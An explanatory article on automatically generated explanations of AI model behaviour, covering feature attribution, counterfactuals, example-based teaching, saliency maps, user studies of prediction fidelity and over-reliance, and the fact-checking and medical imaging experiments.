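# Automatically generated explanations of AI model behaviour for human users

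## What an automatic explanation contains and what it is for

An automatically generated explanation of an AI model is information that software produces about why the model gave a particular output or how it generally behaves. It is meant for people who work with the model, such as a doctor looking at a risk score or an analyst reviewing flagged reports. Research on producing these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI).

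An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The input might be a photograph, a patient's record or a headline, and the output might be a label, a probability, a recommended action or a paragraph of text. In the most common approach, developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes on them. The developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back from training. Nobody writes down the criteria the finished model uses to tell cases apart, and in a large model they are hard to work out from the numbers.

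Knowing a model's accuracy is little help to someone who has to act on a single output. If a detector of false headlines is right nine times in ten, its user still has to work out which outputs are wrong. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt even a perfect test score. The measure of error may leave out something that matters, such as fairness in hiring. Repeated testing may tune the model to the test set, and the cases in real use may come to differ from the training data. They suggest that a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how changing one input feature will change the output. This is a weaker requirement than being able to simulate the whole model, because a person may be able to predict the effect of a change without being able to predict every output.

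### One decision and the whole model

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists questions that a user has about an AI system. Two of them concern a single decision, namely why the system did what it did and why it did not do something else. The rest, such as when the system succeeds, when it fails and how to correct it, concern the system as a whole. Researchers call an explanation of one decision "local" and a description of the whole model "global".

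A medical case shows why the difference matters. Weld and Bansal retell it from work by Caruana and colleagues, who trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model was highly accurate on its test set, yet it had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data had typically received prompt and aggressive treatment, so the model would badly underestimate the danger to an asthmatic whom nobody had treated. In an explanation of one patient's score, asthma might pass as one small contribution among dozens. A plot of its contribution across all patients makes the error plain to any physician. Such a plot was possible because the model had this form:

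y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the predicted risk on a log-odds scale, β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. People can inspect every term separately, and an expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero.

A description of the whole model can also cover things that plots of its terms don't show. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide explainable AI into data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel of communication. They find that most methods deal with the output and neglect the rest. For a headline detector, the neglected information might be that it learned from English headlines of a certain period, mostly on health and politics, that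 it responds to sensational vocabulary, and that it misses falsehoods in sober wording. A user could read explanations of many single headlines without learning any of this.

### Five forms, shown on one headline

Take an invented detector that labels headlines "false" or "not false". Every word has a weight, positive if it pushes towards "false". The detector adds the weights to a starting value of −1.8 and outputs "false" if the total is above zero. For the headline "Doctors stunned as miracle spice cures diabetes", the made-up numbers are these:

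| Start | Doctors | stunned | as | miracle | spice | cures | diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | −0.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.3 |

The label is "false", and a standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−1.3), turns the total into a probability of about 79%.

The word scores are already a kind of explanation, called feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, software draws the scores over the pixels to make a saliency map. The table shows that "miracle" counted most and that "Doctors" counted slightly the other way. Because this detector only adds, the scores are its entire mechanism, and the reader can work out what would happen without any given word. In a neural network, the effect of a word usually depends on the words around it, so one score per word is a summary and may hide the interaction.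 The scores also don't explain why "miracle" weighs 1.6, which depends on the training data.

Explanation by example uses that data directly. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes software that takes a model and its training data and returns a small selection of cases from which a person can infer how the model decides. Here it might display two false headlines, "Miracle berry melts fat" and "This root cures arthritis", beside a true one, "Trial finds spice extract lowers blood sugar slightly". The reader needs no arithmetic but has to infer what the detector responds to. The two false headlines share both a subject, home remedies, and a style, and the display doesn't show which of these the detector uses.

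A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, removing "miracle" lowers the total to −0.3 and flips the label. This kind of explanation suits the way people ask for reasons. Weld and Bansal cite Tim Miller's review of psychological research, which found that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. But usually more than one change would flip the label, and a user who sees only one doesn't learn about the others. Suppose "may" has a weight of −0.6 and "ease" has a weight of 0. Then replacing "cures" with "may ease" brings the total to −0.2 and also flips the label.

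Removing "miracle" from the headline changes the detector's label, but the claim about the spice is just as untrue. People confuse what changes a prediction with what changes the world. In the experiments of *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), participants learned about a system that predicted salaries. Those who saw counterfactual explanations gave higher estimates of how far the factors cause salary than those who saw only the predictions, but they did not give higher ratings of how well the factors predict it.

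A rule gives a condition under which the model produces a certain output, such as "if a headline contains both 'miracle' and 'cures', the label is 'false'". People can remember a rule and apply it to new headlines without a computer. This rule is only roughly right for this detector. If "agency" has a weight of −0.7, "warns" has −0.8 and the remaining new words have zero, the headline "Agency warns no miracle pill cures flu" totals −0.8. The detector then outputs "not false", although a user following the rule would expect "false". A longer rule would cover the exception but would be harder to remember.

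Finally, software can produce an explanation in words, for instance that the headline makes an exaggerated medical claim with no evidence behind it. This form is the easiest to read, but in this case it is wrong about the detector, which has no medical knowledge, looked up no evidence and only added eight numbers. The explanation would be a good reason for a person to call the headline false, but it doesn't describe how the detector produced this output. A language model can write a similar explanation of its own answer, known as a self-explanation. This kind of mismatch is much harder to spot in a self-explanation because there is no table of weights to compare it with.

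None of the five would satisfy professional fact-checkers. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) found that fact-checkers need explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps in the information. A detector that weighs words has no evidence to refer to, whatever form its explanation takes.

### What an explanation should change in its reader

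A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who has studied the word scores might conclude that the detector reacts to sensational language and expect it to miss a soberly worded lie, while a person who has read only the account in words might think it checks medical claims and expect it to catch that lie.

Researchers can measure the difference by asking people to predict outputs. Yang and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases in which a person correctly predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Sensitivity is fidelity on the cases the model gets right, and specificity is fidelity on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the headline detector is right on 80 headlines out of 100, and a user correctly predicts 76 of those outputs but only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Fidelity is 80% and sensitivity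 is 95%, but specificity is only 20%. The user fails to predict 16 of the model's 20 errors, the cases where a correct prediction would have been most useful.

Faithfulness is a property of the explanation itself, the degree to which it states what actually produced the output. An explanation can be high in faithfulness but low in fidelity, or the reverse. A printout of every weight in a large neural network is completely faithful but would help nobody predict what the network will do. The unfaithful sentence about exaggerated medical claims might well improve a user's predictions on health headlines, where exaggeration and sensational words tend to occur together, but mislead the same user on a false headline written in sober language. Weld and Bansal raise this worry about any explanation that software constructs after the fact for a model too complex to read, because the user can't be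 sure that it includes all the important details.

The practical danger is over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, cites studies in which explanations raised trust, and warns that they can do so even when they give the reader no meaningful new information. This is partly because people judge more than an explanation's content. For example, an explanation that uses pilots' vocabulary can earn the trust people give to pilots, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Higher trust doesn't show that explanations help people make better decisions, which is harder to determine.

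### Information during the work and after it

The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explainability, though "transparency" is often used for both. Display transparency is real-time information about what a system is doing, which forms part of the operator's awareness of the situation. Explainability means providing backward-looking information about the logic, process or factors behind an action or recommendation. When an operator supervises a drone, a screen showing its current goal, planned route and confidence in a target provides display transparency, while an account at the debriefing of why it left the route is an explanation.

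An explanation differs from a live display more in timing and purpose than in content, since a live display may also include reasons. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding an agent's reasoning to a basic display raised people's correct use of its advice by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty as well raised these by a further 2% and 14%.

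The committee thinks people under time pressure decide mainly from the live display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to later decisions. When there is time to read, as at a fact-checker's desk, both the display and the explanations can affect the current decision. The National Academies cite a counter-argument that operators in demanding military settings are too overloaded to review a system's performance as it happens, so they must get the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Either approach is harder when the system keeps learning, because the user's mental model goes out of date.

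### From rule traces to opaque networks

Automatic explanation is about as old as practical AI advice. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used if-then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. One rule, translated into English, is roughly: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. According to the team's retrospective chapter, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the program, added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then saw that an English version would also help doctors.

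*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with the later, fuller version. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the one still open. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. HOW showed the grounds for an established fact, sometimes only that the doctor had said so earlier.

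These traces were faithful almost by construction, since the program printed the rules it was using. But the rules omitted the medical mechanisms behind their conclusions, so students in particular could learn little from them. The program also did not track the conversation, even though a simple question could mean four or five things depending on what the user already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) responded with a prototype that tailored its explanations to the user's needs and expertise.

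Chakraborti et al. (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, later called explanation that takes no account of the listener a soliloquy, and judged it wholly inadequate when the person's picture of the task differs from the system's. They proposed instead an algorithm that looks for changes to the person's picture that would make the system's plan the best one in that picture. The National Academies objected that long traces at best give people more than they want to know, and at worst give them reasoning they cannot follow.

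By then the more pressing difficulty was that the best-performing systems had no rules to print. Deep neural networks combine very many features in nonlinear ways. Gunning and Aha write that the most accurate methods often appear to be the least explainable, though their graph of this relationship is only notional. Weld and Bansal argue that readable models can compete with opaque ones when a problem has a moderate number of meaningful features, as in the pneumonia case, but fall well behind on text, images or sound, which have millions of features.

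DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. The programme pursued three strategies: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building models with a readable structure, and experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. Eleven teams developed systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insist that software cannot grade an explanation by itself, so the plan called for experiments in which people worked with full, partial or no explanations, and for measures of their satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust. One of the eleven teams, at Rutgers University, worked on Bayesian teaching, which chooses the training examples that best convey a model's inference. DARPA co-sponsored the 2021 study in which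 Yang and colleagues tested it on people.

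## Choosing examples and highlighting pixels to teach people how a model decides

Bayesian teaching chooses examples according to what the person reading the explanation is likely to conclude from them, as a schoolteacher does for pupils. Software by Yang and colleagues tries many sets of training images on a simulated learner, a program that stands in for the person, and picks a set that leads the simulated learner to the same output as the model.

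One trial of their experiment used a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, which the model had labelled "flagpole". Participants saw the photograph and had to predict whether the model would label it "barn" or "flagpole". In the fullest version of the trial, they also saw two other photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, with a saliency map for each of the five images.

### Selecting the four images

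The model to be explained, or target model, was ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and its last layer turns that vector into a label.

The simulated learner has to infer a category from two pictures of it, which that last layer can't do. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model that treats each category as a cloud of points and calculates the probability that a new point belongs to the same cloud as a few known ones. The labels that participants had to predict also came from this modified network. The target model and the simulated learner therefore shared all their parameters, but the target based its decisions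 on about 100,000 training images in 100 categories, while the learner used only the four images in the trial.

The rule for selecting those four images is:

P_T({τ} | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, {τ})

Here d\* is the photograph that the participant has to judge, y\* is the label the model gave it ("flagpole"), and {τ} is a candidate set of example images. The right-hand side is the probability that the learner, f_L, labels d\* as y\* given only {τ}. P_T is the probability of selecting that set. ∝ means "is proportional to", so if one set makes the learner twice as likely as another to reach the model's label, that set is twice as likely to be selected.

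With two labels to choose from, the learner's probability is a simple ratio:

f_L = f(d\* | flagpoles) / [f(d\* | flagpoles) + f(d\* | barns)]

Each f measures how well the photograph fits the category that a pair of examples comes from. If the photograph fits the flagpole pair nine times as well as the barn pair, the learner outputs "flagpole" with probability 0.9. A good set of examples for this trial might therefore contain flagpoles standing above a roof, which resemble the photograph, and barns with nothing on top, which resemble it less.

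Two categories allow about 100 billion such sets, too many to check. The team drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which combine into a million sets. They counted a set as helpful if the learner's probability was above 0.8. For comparison, they chose "random" sets whose probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some would lead the learner to the wrong prediction.

### The same rule applied to pixels

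Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to parts of a picture. The software covers a photograph with a random mask that hides some regions and leaves others visible, runs the masked picture through ResNet-50 and records the probability of the label in question. It repeats this with 1,000 masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks under which the label stayed probable:

E[M | y, d] ≈ Σ mᵢ g_L(y | d, mᵢ) / Σ g_L(y | d, mᵢ)

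In this formula, d is the image, y the label, mᵢ the i-th mask (a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel) and g_L the probability that ResNet-50 gives to y under that mask. The result is the saliency map. A photograph of seven goldfish shows why averaging is useful. Revealing any one fish is enough for the label "goldfish", so the single best mask might leave out the other six, whereas the average highlights all seven.

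This is the formula of Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, except that the random masks are drawn differently. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that RISE needs a model's output probabilities but no access to its internal workings. The paper recasts SHAP, another popular feature attribution method, as teaching too, with a learner that adds up the scores. None of this establishes whether a map made in this way is faithful to the model.

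For the photograph that participants had to judge, the software drew the map for the label the model had given. In the barn trial, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, so anyone who noticed this could infer that the model's label was probably not "barn". The map is therefore a strong clue to the answer, and software can produce it only after the model has made its decision.

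### What 631 people predicted

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 25 who had answered in less than a second per trial. The remaining 631 read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each then predicted the model's label for 150 photographs, choosing between two options without feedback. The model was wrong on 100 of the photographs and right on 50. One option was always the true category. The other was the model's mistaken label when it was wrong, or a category it often confuses with the true one when it was right.

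There were 15 conditions, which varied in three respects: whether the categories had their real names or were just "A" and "B", whether there were helpful, random or no examples, and whether there were maps, drawn either in colours or by blurring the unimportant regions. The two styles of map gave similar results. The main comparison is between people who saw only the photograph with real category names and people who also had helpful examples and maps:

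| | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.83% | 55.04% | +5.21 points |
| Sensitivity | 85.26% | 78.90% | −6.36 points |
| Specificity | 32.54% | 43.98% | +11.44 points |

A person who recognised every photograph and assumed that the model did too would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a fidelity of 33%. People without explanations were close to this pattern. With explanations, they predicted more of the model's errors but also doubted more of its correct outputs. They still predicted fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than tossing a coin.

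Across all conditions, maps improved people's predictions when the model was wrong and worsened them, to a lesser extent, when it was right. Showing examples made no significant difference in either case. Among people who saw examples, those with helpful sets did better than those with random sets when the model was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. Because the random sets mixed good and misleading examples, this comparison shows that bad examples do harm, but not that good ones are better than none.

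How well participants predicted the model's outputs depended heavily on whether the categories were familiar, which seven raters judged by whether they could tell each pair apart. With familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the model's correct outputs and worse at predicting its errors. Maps weakened both tendencies. Examples helped most when the pair was unfamiliar and the model was right. With two breeds of terrier, for instance, a participant may need the pictures just to learn what the labels mean.

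### Why people expect a model to agree with them

Yang and colleagues explain these results by belief projection, in which people predict that the model will judge a case as they would. Psychologists have found that people do this with other people they know little about. But the participants might have thought that the robot was usually right. On easy photographs, both assumptions lead to the same prediction because the participant's own answer is correct. The effect of familiarity doesn't fully distinguish them either, because people may expect a robot to make fewer mistakes on easy photographs.

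Decisions with no correct answer provide a cleaner test. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make nine choices involving small sums of money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, when its instructions were to choose on behalf of a human user. The analysis describes a prediction as a sum of three parts:

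prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the model's departure from that average)

Someone who understood the model perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Participants gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. They had anticipated about a fifth of the difference between themselves and the model, so r was 0.20, the highest value for any of the nine problems. The lowest was 0.08. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, people cooperated 57% of the time and predicted 51% for the model, which cooperated 10% of the time.

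People's predictions also tracked their own choices. The correlation between the two (ρ) was between 0.37 and 0.46 for the two gambling problems and one about waiting for money. A general belief that the model is competent can't explain this, because participants were all predicting the same number and their predictions varied with their own tastes. He and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of generative AI projected less or predicted better. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants. They projected their own choices about as strongly but were much more accurate, since other people resemble them on average.

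### The price of spotting errors

Two thirds of the cases in the 2021 image experiment were model errors. Most models that people use are right much more often than that, which changes what the results imply. Yang and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but their figures allow it. Let a be the share of cases on which the model is right, and suppose that sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in the experiment. Fidelity in per cent is then:

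with explanations: 78.90a + 43.98(1 − a)

without explanations: 85.26a + 32.54(1 − a)

Overall fidelity is the same with and without explanations when the model's accuracy is a = 11.44 / (11.44 + 6.36), or about 64%. If the model is right more often than that, explanations lower overall fidelity. At 76% accuracy, fidelity would be roughly 70.5% with explanations and 72.6% without. This supposes that explanations have the same effects at any accuracy, which may not hold, because the experimenters chose categories that are easy to confuse, and people who saw fewer errors might react differently to the same maps.

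Lower fidelity could still be worth accepting. At 76% accuracy, a model makes 240 errors in 1,000 cases. People with explanations would foresee about 27 more of those errors, but they would also wrongly expect an error on about 48 more of the 760 correct outputs. The explanations are worthwhile if an unforeseen error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a needless check. Missing a tumour is far worse than taking a second look at a healthy scan, so explanations would be worthwhile there. But the required ratio rises with accuracy. At 95%, the model makes only 50 errors, and an unforeseen one would have to be more than ten times as bad as a needless check.

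### How much of the gain comes from teaching

Bayesian teaching is based on the idea that a good model of the learner leads to good explanations, which the experiment only partly supports. The simulated learner was a copy of the target network and did not represent a person's expectations about the model. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that ResNet-50 fits human labels well, and that people and the network had difficulty distinguishing the same categories. That is reasonable when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the simulated learner can infer "flagpole" from the four examples while a person sees a barn in the photograph. In the data, the learner's probability predicted human fidelity on the model's correct outputs but had no relation to it on the errors.

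The improvement in spotting errors came mainly from the maps, which depend little on a theory of the learner. RISE produces essentially the same maps without such a theory, and the "learner" in the pixel formula is ResNet-50 itself.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, compared the two kinds of explanation more directly, with 40 people in each of four groups. Some of the 89 pictures were "natural adversarial" images, meaning unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels although people find them easy. The regression coefficients in the paper imply these chances of a correct prediction for a typical participant:

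| | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, model right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary image, model wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Adversarial image, model wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

On adversarial images, maps added about 23 points and examples about 10. The paper describes the gain from maps as four times the gain from examples, which is more than its coefficients suggest. Adding examples to the maps made predictions slightly worse in every row. This contradicts the hope expressed in the main study that the two would complement each other, at least for pictures of things people already know.

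### Doctors and chest X-rays

The participants in these experiments were members of the public looking at everyday objects. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried the method on seven radiology residents and one medical student, using it to explain AlbuNet, a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. For each pixel of an X-ray, AlbuNet calculates the probability that the pixel belongs to an affected region, and it outputs "present" if enough pixels have a high enough probability. The simulated learner had the same design but set its thresholds from four X-rays: a correct alarm, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. From 10,000 such sets, the software chose one that led the learner to AlbuNet's output with near certainty.

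The doctors first diagnosed eight X-rays, four of which AlbuNet had got wrong. For each X-ray, they then studied the four examples and the saliency maps and predicted AlbuNet's output. On average, they predicted six of the eight correctly. A doctor who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected AlbuNet to agree would have predicted only four correctly, so the doctors were doing more than projecting their own diagnoses.

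Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped, but nobody made predictions without them, so there is no baseline. A simpler possible explanation is that the saliency map showed AlbuNet's own pixel probabilities, which determine its output. A doctor who saw a large bright patch could more or less tell the answer without learning anything from the examples.

A further test supports the same conclusion. The doctors saw 16 more X-rays along with AlbuNet's output and decided whether to certify it for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Half the X-rays came with a map and half with a map and examples, but adding the examples made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, the doctors said one reason was that AlbuNet's answer was correct, so they had presumably misread the X-ray in the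 same way. Knowing more about how the model works would not necessarily have prevented that.

### A theory of how people read saliency maps

Three of the researchers behind the main study later returned to its weak point, the simulated learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, acknowledge that its predictions had correlated only weakly with the human data, and that it had left out belief projection. Their replacement is a model of the person. It assumes that people begin with their own view of the image and then compare the saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. In symbols:

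P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

Here x is the image, e is the displayed map, c is a label, and the sum runs over all available labels. P(c | x) is how strongly the person expects c before seeing the map, and P(c | e, x) is how strongly they expect it afterwards. The similarity s, between 0 and 1, compares the displayed map with the one the person would draw for c, and λ sets how fast the fit falls as the two maps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the less similar two things are, the less people apply what they know about one to the other.

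Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone looking at the barn photograph thinks the model's label is "barn" with 80% probability and "flagpole" with 20%. The displayed map highlights the weathervane, so its similarity is 0.9 to the map this person would draw for "flagpole" and 0.3 to the one for "barn". With λ = 4, the map fits "flagpole" about eleven times as well, since e^(4 × 0.6) ≈ 11. The odds on "flagpole" therefore rise from 1:4 to 11:4, which is a probability of about 73%. A map that highlighted the whole building would have strengthened the person's mistaken expectation of "barn".

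The researchers tested the theory with three groups of people and the same 89 images as in the adversarial study. One group of 41 predicted the model's labels without maps, and their answers supplied the starting expectations. Another 137 people outlined the regions they thought important for one of the two labels. The researchers then used the theory to predict how a further 46 people would answer when they saw the real maps. Across the images, predicted and actual fidelity had a correlation of 0.86. Some of that agreement comes from the starting expectations, which were themselves human answers to the same images. In a stricter test, adding the comparison of maps improved on those expectations alone by a small but statistically reliable margin.

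Maps raised fidelity by 8 points on average but lowered it on 33 of the 89 images. Developers could withhold misleading maps if they had a theory that identified those 33 images in advance, but neither RISE nor the 2021 learner can do this. For now, it would take a lot of work, because people have to draw maps for every image first.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Explanations of single outputs take up the user's attention on every case. An alternative is to teach people, before they start work, which kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, also choose examples for a simulated person, but a simpler one. This person has a habit of relying on the model or not, and remembers a few examples, each with a lesson attached. They apply the lesson if a new case is close enough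 to a remembered example, and otherwise follow their habit.

The software chooses examples one at a time, each time picking the one that would most reduce the joint errors of person and model. It also gives each example a radius that sets how far its lesson extends. If the same advice is right for every case within a radius, this procedure guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. Learners answer each chosen question, see the correct answer and the model's answer, look at two contrasting cases from the edge of the region, and write down a rule in their own words.

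In the experiment, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could leave any question to an AI system. The system was a fake, always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers had first examined a real one and found few regions of error, all small, which suggests a limit to the approach. After nine lessons, 50 people scored 58.2 on a measure of how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Fifty people without lessons scored 57.6, although they had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding. The half of the taught group who wrote down the right rules, such as that the AI was bad at a certain topic, scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. The people who found the rules may have been more careful in general, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap.

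Software might put the pattern into words for the half of learners who can't. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, collect data on when people rely on a model and search for groups of similar cases where people should rely on it differently. A language model describes each group, then refines its description using counterexamples that the software finds, such as cases that match the description but lie outside the group. People learn the resulting rules in a training session. The training raised the accuracy of people working with the model by 5.2% when they were spotting traffic lights in noisy pictures. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from a language model, and showing them the rules as recommendations without training made them less accurate.

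Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the method had failed with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. One possible reason was that its errors followed no teachable pattern, so they measured two properties of a group of questions. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors and gets 20 of 60 algebra questions wrong, algebra has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. The team set 0.5 as the minimum error ratio for a pattern worth teaching.

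Such patterns did exist. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill met it, accounting for 11.2% of errors. Both models are now long out of date, and if the trend has continued, a short list of weak topics would cover even less of a current model's errors.

Finding the patterns automatically was the weaker step. The team rated how closely several methods' descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25, a level at which descriptions often leave out something important. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came close to 4.

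Stringham and colleagues also changed the measure of success. Joint accuracy does not improve if a person learns that the model is bad at statistics but still cannot answer the question without it. They instead asked 20 people, before and after teaching, whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions. The lessons were the same machine-written ones that had failed in 2023. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). No group answered twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

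The results also varied widely by subject. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% for questions about general world facts, and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics. It fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. The lessons mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question.

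## Deciding how much detail to show

Anyone who designs an explanation has to leave things out, and a shortened explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. The three largest word scores in the invented headline detector's table are +1.6 for "miracle", +1.1 for "stunned" and +0.9 for "cures". Someone who sees only these three would add them up to +3.6 and expect the label to stay "false" if "miracle" were removed, since +2.0 would remain. But the label would change, because the full total also includes a starting value of −1.8 and smaller scores that add up to −0.5. Showing the full table prevents this mistake, but users then have to read eight numbers for every headline.

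*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested how well people answered questions using explanations of varying complexity. Extra lines slowed people down most and repeated terms least. People also liked the complex versions less, but they got nearly as many answers right. A follow-up with six experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that people were faster with a few long lines than with many simple ones, so splitting an explanation into small steps doesn't necessarily make it quicker to read.

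More complex explanations slowed these participants down but did not cause them to make more mistakes. A person with many headlines to check may not have the extra time, and may skip the explanation or misread it. A survey of experiments, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), concludes that a moderate level of detail could help people understand a system. That is sensible but hard to apply, because what counts as moderate depends on the reader and the task. Fact checking is a useful case to study because several groups of researchers have tried different amounts and kinds of explanation on similar material.

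### More detail at a price

Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of detail in explanations in *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems*. Participants judged news statements and learned to predict the output of an AI system, with explanations based on examples and on attributes. More detailed explanations were more useful for understanding the system, but people needed more time and attention to make sense of them. This account relies on the summary by Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*.

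The summary doesn't give the size of either effect, so a designer can't use it to decide how much detail is enough. The task also matters. Linder's participants had to learn to predict the system, which gave them a reason to study its explanations, but most users of a fact-checking tool just want to know whether a story is true.

All five of Linder's co-authors also worked on an experiment closer to that situation. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, built a news-reviewing website with an AI assistant. The assistant averaged the scores of four detectors, which the team had trained on 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and about 30,600 related articles. Each detector came with its own kind of explanation:

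| Detector | What it reads | What its explanation shows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with attention | Headline | Heatmap of the words in the headline | 72.00% |
| Neural network with attention at two levels | Headline and related articles | A score for each article, and its three most important sentences | 76.04% |
| 60 decision trees that imitate a neural network | Headline, articles and their sources | Shares of influence for headline, article text and source | 72.08% |
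| Neural network with attention | Headline and related articles | Heatmap of the words in the articles | not given |

Attention is a set of weights that a neural network calculates to set how much it draws on each word or sentence. The combined assistant was right 73.65% of the time on test data, slightly less often than the best of its four parts.

The team recruited 220 online workers and analysed data from 201. One group had no assistant, and another saw the assistant's prediction and its confidence. Three more groups also had explanations: the two heatmaps, the scores for articles and sources, or all of these. Participants worked through a queue in which half the stories were false, until they had shared 12 they believed to be true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Participants had to click to see the assistant's predictions and explanations. The team arranged the queue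 so that one wrong prediction followed every three right ones, so every assistant was right 75% of the time. The team did not tell participants which predictions were wrong.

During the last four stories, a pop-up asked participants what the assistant would predict. Those with all the explanations answered 62.20% of these questions correctly, compared with 54.65% for those with only the heatmaps, a statistically significant difference. But no group with explanations did significantly better than the group that saw only predictions and confidence.

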